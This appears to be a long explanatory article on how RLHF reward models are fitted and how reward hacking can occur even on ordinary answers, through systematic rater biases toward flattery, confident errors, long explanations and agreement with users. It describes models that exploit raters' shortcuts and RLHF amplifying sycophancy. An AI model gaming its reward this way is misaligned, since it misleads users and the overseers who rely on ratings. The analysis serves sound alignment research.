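# Reward exploits that lie inside the training distribution

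## How human preferences become a reward, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where they cannot write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. For example, a program cannot easily check whether an explanation is clear or whether a reply to an anxious user has the right tone. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as being, by 2026, one part of a longer training process in which models also learn to imitate example answers and undergo reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can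 verify.

Developers use the learned prediction as a proxy for the quality they care about, but the two can differ. Reward hacking means getting a high score in ways that fail to serve, or that harm, the purpose behind the score. Some exploits are easy to see, such as Lambert's examples of models that repeat text, switch languages or fill their output with special characters. Others, such as flattery, padding and confident mistakes, look like normal writing. They occur in the answers that people compare, and people sometimes prefer answers that contain them.

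### From comparisons to a score

The process starts with a model that can already answer questions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy, a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The base policy is the model before optimization. Developers sample two answers to a prompt from the policy and show both to a rater, a person whose judgments serve as training labels. The rater picks the better answer, and the records of these choices are the preference data. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, this step used about 33,000 prompts.

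Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but usually reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed raters four answers at once so that they could compare more options for each prompt they read. On these four-way comparisons, where random guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of a text and 46% when judging summaries of Reddit posts.

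Raters also judge answers relative to each other. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. It may only be clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative.

The next step turns these choices into a number. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a prompt and an answer. To fit it, developers most often use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

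$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will choose the first. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. If the two answers' scores differ by 1, the loss is about 0.31 when the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and about 1.31 when the rater chose the other. If raters pick the first answer 73 times out of 100, the total loss is smallest at a score difference of ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The fitted difference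 is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first answer over the second. Whether the first answer is true affects this calculation only by influencing the raters' choices.

The resulting score is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the developers want the score to measure, and researchers can only approximate it using known correct answers or careful expert judgment.

### Optimizing the policy against the score

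The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so every answer that best-of-N returns is an ordinary sample from the base policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty for the distance. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a single answer, the reward after the penalty is

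$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in this expression is the KL divergence.

The penalty can grow large for answers that the base policy rarely gives, but it stays small for common ones. With $\beta$ = 0.1, if training makes a very rare answer a million times more probable, the logarithm is 13.8 and the penalty is 1.38. An answer that the base policy already gives one time in five can become at most five times more probable, so its logarithm is at most about 1.6 and its penalty at most about 0.16.

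Ziegler and colleagues included a KL penalty to preserve variety, keep the text coherent, and stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

Best-of-N also has a KL divergence, even though it trains nothing, because selection changes the distribution of answers. The usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for N = 16 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000. In both procedures, optimization pressure means how strongly training or selection favors high-scoring answers. KL divergence is a convenient measure of this pressure within one procedure but a poor one for comparing procedures. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than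 best-of-N when it reached a similar result. They also warned that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, while working on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." RLHF turns the reward model, which is a measure of answer quality, into a target.

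Gao and colleagues measured the effect for language models. Because human labels are expensive, they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the raters, and they treated its scores as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. On 90,000 of these the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against them. The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy reward went on rising. For best-of-N the true reward followed a simple curve:

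$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength above). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and selection beyond that point makes answers worse. The researchers chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment that went up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimization before answers got worse.

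The usual explanation for the fall is distance from the data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers are always better in the preference data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct for answers of normal length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps but still raises the score. They expected failures of this sort to account for most of the decline in their curves. On this explanation, the proxy is reliable in the familiar region, meaning the kinds of prompts and answers that are well represented in the preference data and that the base policy often produces. It fails when the policy moves far outside that region.

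A practical recipe follows, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call the consensus: keep the policy within a fixed KL budget. They asked how large the budget should be for a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward over the base policy cannot exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the data cannot support any further gain. The budget should therefore grow with the amount of preference data, but only as its logarithm. The researchers tested this form with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of labels and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained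 between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. In their theory labels may be noisy, but the answer with the higher true reward is always the more likely choice. More comparisons can then only help.

### The case for continual correction

Developers have a reasonable reply to this form of Goodhart's law. If the reward model fails because the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's data, developers can detect the change in the answers before the failure occurs. They can track KL divergence or use another distribution-shift alarm, which is any monitor that warns when answers look unlike the data used to train or validate the reward model. When the alarm triggers, they can pause, sample answers from the current policy, ask raters to compare them and retrain the reward model. This extends the range of answers on which the reward is reliable as the policy changes, so an error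 should last only until the next round of labels.

This is established practice. Ziegler and colleagues did it in 2019, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run as new comparisons arrived. On the Reddit summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model had been trained only on the base policy's answers. On simpler tasks of writing in a given style, the fresh data made no clear difference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a slower cycle, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The company trained the best policy it could, had crowd-workers compare that policy's answers, added the results to the older data, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. It expected the new comparisons to make the reward model more accurate at high scores,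 where most of an optimized policy's answers fall. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits this kind of iteration with significant improvements in both Claude and Meta's Llama 2, and says it helps by reducing the out-of-distribution problem. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues say one advantage of human feedback is that developers can adjust the reward to shifts in distribution while the system learns.

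Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing a reinforcement learning run into $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If the fitted constants stay the same across stages and the distances add up, the final true reward rises by $\beta d \log k$, so policies that move farthest from their starting point benefit most. But the stages don't change the $\alpha$ term, so they don't remove any loss that the policy incurs from the first step, before distance matters.

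### Whether the reward can be wrong near its own data

Continual correction works only if the new labels are right. Experiments in which a large reward model supplies the labels cannot test this, because the labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it does not capture a second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. This gap can arise, for instance, when raters choose an answer that only appears to meet their intent.

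In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models on 60,000 human comparisons, collecting new labels throughout training. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries. They may have been right, since copying is an easy way to be accurate and the instructions did not forbid it. But the researchers also suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the models had learned to exploit this habit. Having the same pool of raters evaluate the finished model could not show whether its summaries were better or only suited the raters' shortcut.

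Can the proxy reward be wrong even inside the familiar region, about answers that the raters have seen many times and the base policy gives every day? In an invented example, a user writes that a coat costs 100 dollars, that the shop is taking off 20% and then another 20%, and that the price must be 60 dollars. One answer is, "Exactly right, and nicely worked out! Two discounts of 20% make 40%, so you'll pay 60 dollars." The other is, "It will be 64 dollars. The second discount applies to the reduced price of 80 dollars."

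Suppose 60 out of 100 raters, reading quickly, choose the first answer, which is wrong. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives it a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.4. Best-of-N will return it whenever these two answers are the leading candidates, and reinforcement learning will make it more common. Another 10,000 comparisons from raters with the same habit would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. A distribution-shift alarm would not flag either answer, since both are short, fluent and typical of the data.

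## Telling unfamiliar inputs apart from wrong labels

The wrong answer about the coat earns a high score because the labels favor it. A reward model can also give a high score to text that no rater would choose, because its training data contained nothing similar. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored well above good answers. Having raters label the gibberish would correct its score at once, but more labels on the coat answers would not correct theirs. Developers therefore need to know what caused a wrong score before they pay for more labels.

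### Three parts of the error

Take two answers to one prompt, and let Δ stand for the difference between their scores. The fitted reward model gives a difference Δr. Now imagine that new raters from the same pool labeled the same comparisons many times over, and that developers refitted the model each time. The average of the results is Δr̄. The whole pool of raters has a preference too, and Δh is the logarithm of the odds that a member of the pool chooses the first answer. Finally, Δr* is the true difference on the same scale, the log-odds that careful and well-informed judges would choose that answer. The reward model's error is the sum of three parts:

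$$\Delta r - \Delta r^* = \underbrace{(\Delta r - \Delta \bar r)}_{\text{random label noise}} + \underbrace{(\Delta \bar r - \Delta h)}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}} + \underbrace{(\Delta h - \Delta r^*)}_{\text{systematic label error}}$$

Random label noise comes from which raters happen to see a pair and which answer they happen to choose. Its average is zero, and its typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If 62% of the rater pool prefer one answer, 100 labels on that pair give an estimated score difference of about 0.49, give or take 0.21. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to 0.02.

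The error from unfamiliar inputs is a gap between the model and its own raters. It is usually small where comparisons are dense and can be large where they are sparse. Covariate shift exposes it: the inputs change, while the correct judgment of each input stays the same. More comparisons of the old prompts and answers do little to reduce this error. Comparisons of the new answers do reduce it, which is why retraining on the policy's current output can work. (This part of the sum also includes errors from a reward model too small to fit the ratings, and those can occur close to the data.)

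Systematic label error is the difference between the pool's verdict, Δh, and the truth, Δr*. Neither depends on how many labels developers collect, so collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't change the error.

Labeling mistakes that favor neither answer are fairly harmless. Suppose 80% of raters favor the better answer, but every rater records the wrong choice one time in five. The recorded share falls to 68% and the fitted difference from 1.39 to 0.75, but the better answer still scores higher. More labels will not restore the lost difference, so strictly the loss belongs to the systematic term. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models were fairly robust when labels were flipped at random in four preference datasets, and that their predictions drifted toward 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward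 models, declined gradually from 84.3% without added noise to 53.2% when every label was random.

Error rates also vary from pair to pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, at 39%. The same average can produce very different rewards, depending on how the errors are distributed. If raters err 39% of the time on every pair, the better answer gets the higher reward on every pair once there are enough labels. If they err 62% of the time on one kind of pair and less often elsewhere, the average can still be 39%, but the worse answer gets the higher reward on that kind of pair.

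Independent effects on raters' judgments average out if they are centered on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction survives averaging even when the raters are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where they propose that stressful working conditions may shift what raters reward. They haven't yet shown that stress has this effect, but the statistical point holds whatever the cause.

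Agreement among raters also doesn't show that they are right. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models each rater as adding a personal bonus to answers with some attribute, such as length or formatting. Suppose the attribute is worthless and three raters add bonuses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their choices would have the same probabilities if the attribute were worth 0.5 and their bonuses were −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The paper proves that, in general, votes determine the differences between raters' biases but not the average bias. Comparing raters can therefore reveal an unusual rater, but detecting a bias they all share requires information from outside the votes.

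### Correct labels that fit more than one reward

Even when raters judge every pair correctly, their labels can leave the reward undetermined. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be longer. Suppose the reward is $aI + bL$, where $I$ is 1 for an informative answer and $L$ is 1 for a long one, and each is 0 otherwise. If every informative answer in the data is long and every uninformative one is short, the comparisons determine only the sum $a + b$. If that sum is 1, the model might reward information alone ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) or length alone ($a = 0$, $b = 1$), and both fit the labels equally well. A long but uninformative answer scores 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

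Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this kind of ambiguity does not depend on sample size. A feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that matters. If the two features are not perfectly correlated, more data of the same kind helps, but slowly. In an ordinary linear regression, separating the effects of two features with a correlation of 0.9 takes about five times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated.

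This error belongs to the middle part of the sum above, since raters would have judged the padded answer correctly if they had seen it. But the answer can still look familiar, because it is fluent, on topic and of normal length, and only the combination of length and emptiness is rare. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives evidence that this happens. It isolated superficial features of this sort, found that reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and traced the disagreement to imbalances between chosen and rejected answers in the training data. The disagreement suggests that the composition of the data was more at fault than human judgment, although the training labels did not come from the people in the study.

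The sources of error respond differently to what developers can do about them:

| Source of error | More comparisons of the same kind | New kinds of comparison, same raters | Better judges, same comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Little effect | Shrinks | No effect |
| Random label noise | Shrinks | Little effect | Shrinks |
| Feature left undetermined | No effect if the features always occur together | Shrinks if the comparisons separate the features | No effect |
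| Systematic label error | No effect | No effect | Shrinks |

### A 62% majority for the wrong answer

An invented example, based on the setup in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), shows how systematic label error looks in the usual statistics. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. In the example, every prompt states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. On each pair, 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. Labels are unlimited and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them, so random label noise and unfamiliar inputs add no error.

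The Bradley-Terry fit then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. This difference is the reward gap, the average proxy reward of answers with the unwanted feature minus that of answers without it on the same prompt. Optimizing the proxy reward will favor agreement.

On new labels from the same raters, the model predicts the agreeing answer every time and matches about 62% of the labels. No model that sees only the text can do better, because the raters split the same way on every pair. Yet the model ranks every pair wrongly when judged by the truth. A model with the gap reversed would rank every pair correctly but match only 38% of the labels, and its average loss would be 0.78 instead of 0.66, so the wrong model would score better in both training and validation.

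In a realistic dataset these pairs would be a small minority. Suppose they make up 5% of the validation data and the model matches the raters on 75% of the other pairs. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 62%, or 74.35%. That is 0.65 points below 75%, about one standard error on a test of 5,000 pairs. Ranking all the false-belief pairs correctly would lower the measured accuracy to 73.15%.

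Real pairs are less uniform, so a majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive reward gap. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap's sign depends on the average log-odds, which means a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones. If raters favor agreement 62% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, they favor it 56% of the time overall, but the average gap is slightly below zero.

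An imperfect reward model can keep the bias too. According to a bound in the same paper, the gap is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $B$ is the average log-odds, $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error in predicting the raters' choice probabilities, and all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $B$ = 0.49 and $\delta$ = 0.2, the gap is certain to be positive as long as the average error stays below about 8 percentage points. When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, roughly 30–40% of prompts had a positive gap. On the majority of prompts, then, these models favored correction.

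### Where this fits in Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a measure can break its link to a goal. The causal form involves an intervention that changes the link, and the adversarial form involves another agent with its own aims. The regressional and extremal forms can arise from selection by score alone.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus unbiased noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answer also favors answers whose noise happens to be positive. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. The score overstates the answer's quality, but a higher score still predicts higher quality. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post by Garrabrant on which the paper builds,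 calls this form the most benign and advises choosing the highest-scoring option anyway. Random label noise has much the same effect, even when none of the answers are unusual.

Extremal Goodhart is the error from unfamiliar inputs. It occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons. The learned relationship may be an approximation that was only accurate near the original data, or the true relationship may change beyond some threshold. A wind gauge may read too low, for example, in wind stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that typical outputs avoid the extremal form. Limiting KL divergence is a defense against extremal Goodhart.

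The distribution of the noise also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed discrepancies between measure and goal produce only a weak effect. But if the discrepancies follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large ones are common enough that the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Systematic label error fits neither form well. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant is "Ignored Additional Cause", in which the measure depends on the goal plus some other factor $X$. They treat this as a worse regressional effect if $X$ is distributed like ordinary noise, and otherwise as a kind of extremal failure. Neither description covers a factor that is high exactly where quality is low. Suppose that on a false-belief prompt the correcting answer has a quality of 1 and the agreeing answer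 0, and that raters add 1.5 for agreement. The scores are then 1 and 1.5, which gives the gap of about 0.5 from the example. The worse answer gets the higher score, although neither answer is extreme. In general, the score and the quality $G$ are negatively correlated whenever $\mathrm{Cov}(G, X) < -\mathrm{Var}(G)$.

### Two formal definitions of reward hacking

The formal definitions of reward hacking leave room for errors on ordinary answers, but neither describes the false-belief example well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With $J_r(\pi)$ for the average reward $r$ that policy $\pi$ earns, the condition is that some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

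$$J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{r^*}(\pi) > J_{r^*}(\pi').$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward hackable if a change in policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. This definition doesn't mention training data or how far an input is from it. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Cleaning any of these rooms is ordinary behavior for such a robot.

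Skalse and colleagues also prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. If a set of policies contains every small variation on some policy, then the two rewards are hackable on it unless they rank its policies identically or one of the rewards is the same for every policy. This holds even if every policy in the set is close to the base policy. For example, suppose three equally common answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so the proxy ranks them correctly. Moving 10 percentage points of probability away from the middle answer, with 4 going to the best answer and 6 to the worst, raises the average proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers the average true reward by 0.02.

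Training would probably not make that change, because moving probability from the worst answer to the best raises the proxy faster. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hackable proxies relative to a base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the base policy's behavior. A reasonable proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

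That can happen among common answers too. Suppose the base policy gives four answers equally often, with proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 2, 3 and 1. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.4, so the proxy qualifies under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the last answer and earns a true reward of 1, below the base policy's average of 1.5. This counts as reward hacking, even though the base policy gives the same answer a quarter of the time.

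Their main theorem limits how large such a loss can be. For any policy that uses only behavior available to the base policy,

$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{r^*}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_0)}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, each $\sigma$ is the spread of a reward under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is a measure of distance that grows faster than KL divergence when an answer becomes much more common. In the four-answer example the right side is −0.61 and the actual change is −0.45 standard deviations. A positive right side would rule out a loss, but a policy can make it negative without producing a single unusual answer.

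In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues found that hacking policies usually left the familiar region. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking highway on-ramps, where human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely. In their language-model experiment, optimization without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also reports that hacked answers appeared as outliers across 15 datasets. But for language models, Laidlaw and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the source of truth, so their experiments don't cover rater mistakes.

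Their definition can also miss the false-belief example. A policy may gain more on 95% of prompts than it loses on the other 5%. It then beats the base policy on average, so it isn't hacking under the definition. On the false-belief prompts alone, the proxy correlates negatively with the truth, so it doesn't count as a reasonable proxy. The broader, informal sense of reward hacking does cover this case.

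### What it means for an exploit to stay in the familiar region

Optimization always changes how often answers occur, so some covariate shift is unavoidable. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training is a reweighting of the base policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Best-of-N sampling also reweights the base policy's answers, and can make an answer up to N times as common. So we can't define an exploit in the familiar region as one that leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. It also isn't enough that the base policy could have produced the answer, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability.

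An exploit stays in the familiar region if the policy gains proxy reward and loses true reward while still drawing nearly all its answers from a set of typical ones. For each prompt, this set contains answers that are well represented in the preference data and together account for, say, 99% of the base policy's output. Because this definition concerns individual answers, the policy's KL divergence from the base policy need not be small. In the four-answer example, it is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

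The average error in a policy's rewards is the error on each answer weighted by how often the policy gives that answer. When optimization leads the policy to unfamiliar text, it adds answers with large errors that the policy rarely gave before. When optimization favors agreement with false beliefs, the error on each answer stays the same and only the weights change. In this second case, the errors are present before optimization, and careful judges could find them in a sample of the base policy's answers.

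## Which mistakes human raters tend to make

Searching a sample of ordinary answers for systematic label errors requires knowing where raters tend to go wrong. Checking a fact or a calculation can take minutes, but a rater can see almost at once whether an answer reads easily, runs long, sounds confident, agrees with the user or uses familiar phrases. When checking is slow, people use these visible features to judge qualities that are harder to assess.

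In psychology, satisficing is the habit of settling for a good-enough choice, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon in 1956. *Cascading Biases* (2022) looked for signs of it among people who wrote reading-comprehension questions for language datasets. The signs included short working times, little typing and a tendency to list the correct option first. Raters who compare chatbot answers have the same reason to save effort.

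### Easy reading and familiar wording

Text that is easy to read tends to seem true. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged whether statements printed in black or yellow on a white background were true. They judged the yellow statements, which were hard to read, true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true.

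Repetition has a similar effect. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews evidence that repeating a statement makes it easier to process, and that this ease makes people more likely to judge it true. Repeated exposure also makes people like things more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), this effect is strongest when people see something for less than a second and weakens with longer viewing. A rater who skims is therefore probably more susceptible to it than one who reads closely.

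*Verbalized Sampling* argues that raters systematically favor familiar text, reports evidence of this "typicality bias" in preference datasets, and identifies it as a main reason why language models give less varied answers after training. But unfamiliar text is often worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which sampling more randomly made text less coherent but not much more novel, and in which quality fell when text was very probable or very improbable. Preferring the familiar answer is therefore a mistake only when the unfamiliar one is at least as good.

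*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbot answers, lists several possible biases in the votes. Voters may give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and a fast reply may seem more fluent or reliable to them than a slow one with the same content.

### Confident errors

People who know a subject often sound sure of themselves, so listeners take confidence as a sign of competence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether this habit makes raters miss errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 answers,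 and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rates.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers flagged answers for factual errors at about 57% of the researchers' rate in the cautious style and 9% in the assertive style. They also missed more places where an assertive answer misrepresented the user's request.

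The researchers' rates are less certain than the table suggests. With 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, each rate has a standard error of around 5 percentage points. Sampling error could explain much of the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, but not the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%. The table also leaves out refusals, which were much more common in the cautious style. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

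The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers and look for seven kinds of error. The researchers kept the most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one rater noticed usually did not appear in the results.

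In an earlier experiment in the same study, one group of crowdworkers rated 900 answers from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten types of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also struggled to judge one quality separately from the others. When the researchers paired a prompt with an answer written for a different prompt, raters marked more factual errors in the answer, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

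Hosking and colleagues then looked for signs that models learn raters' preference for confidence during training. Across answers, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality scores was 0.68. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded the most assertive and Cohere's Command 52B the least. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. But the models also differed in other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. A firmer test would start from the same base model and vary only the training.

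### Long explanations

A long explanation takes a human writer time, so readers can reasonably take length as a sign of effort. A language model can produce one in almost no time. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much length alone affects readers. In the relevant experiments, 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was correct. The researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. For one of the three models, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about 9 words.

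People trusted short explanations more than bare answers, and long explanations more than short ones, but the explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the researchers found no evidence that this difference was real.

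The explanations left out information contained in the models' own probabilities. In a separate experiment with the models' default explanations, people scored about 0.59 on the same measure, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Most participants also didn't know enough to check the answers to the exam questions. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

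Longer text doesn't always influence raters more. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), college-educated Americans rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, then read explanations written by a model. The explanations changed their ratings, but the effect of length was close to zero and slightly negative. People may have relied less on length because they can judge common-sense questions from their own experience. The effect of length probably has a limit in preference data too. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

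### Answers that agree with the user

People tend to accept statements that fit what they already believe, a finding that *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* links to research on motivated reasoning. If the rater also wrote the prompt, an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. Even a rater with no stake in the matter may see agreement with the user as friendly or helpful.

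*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this preference in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from these features alone. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

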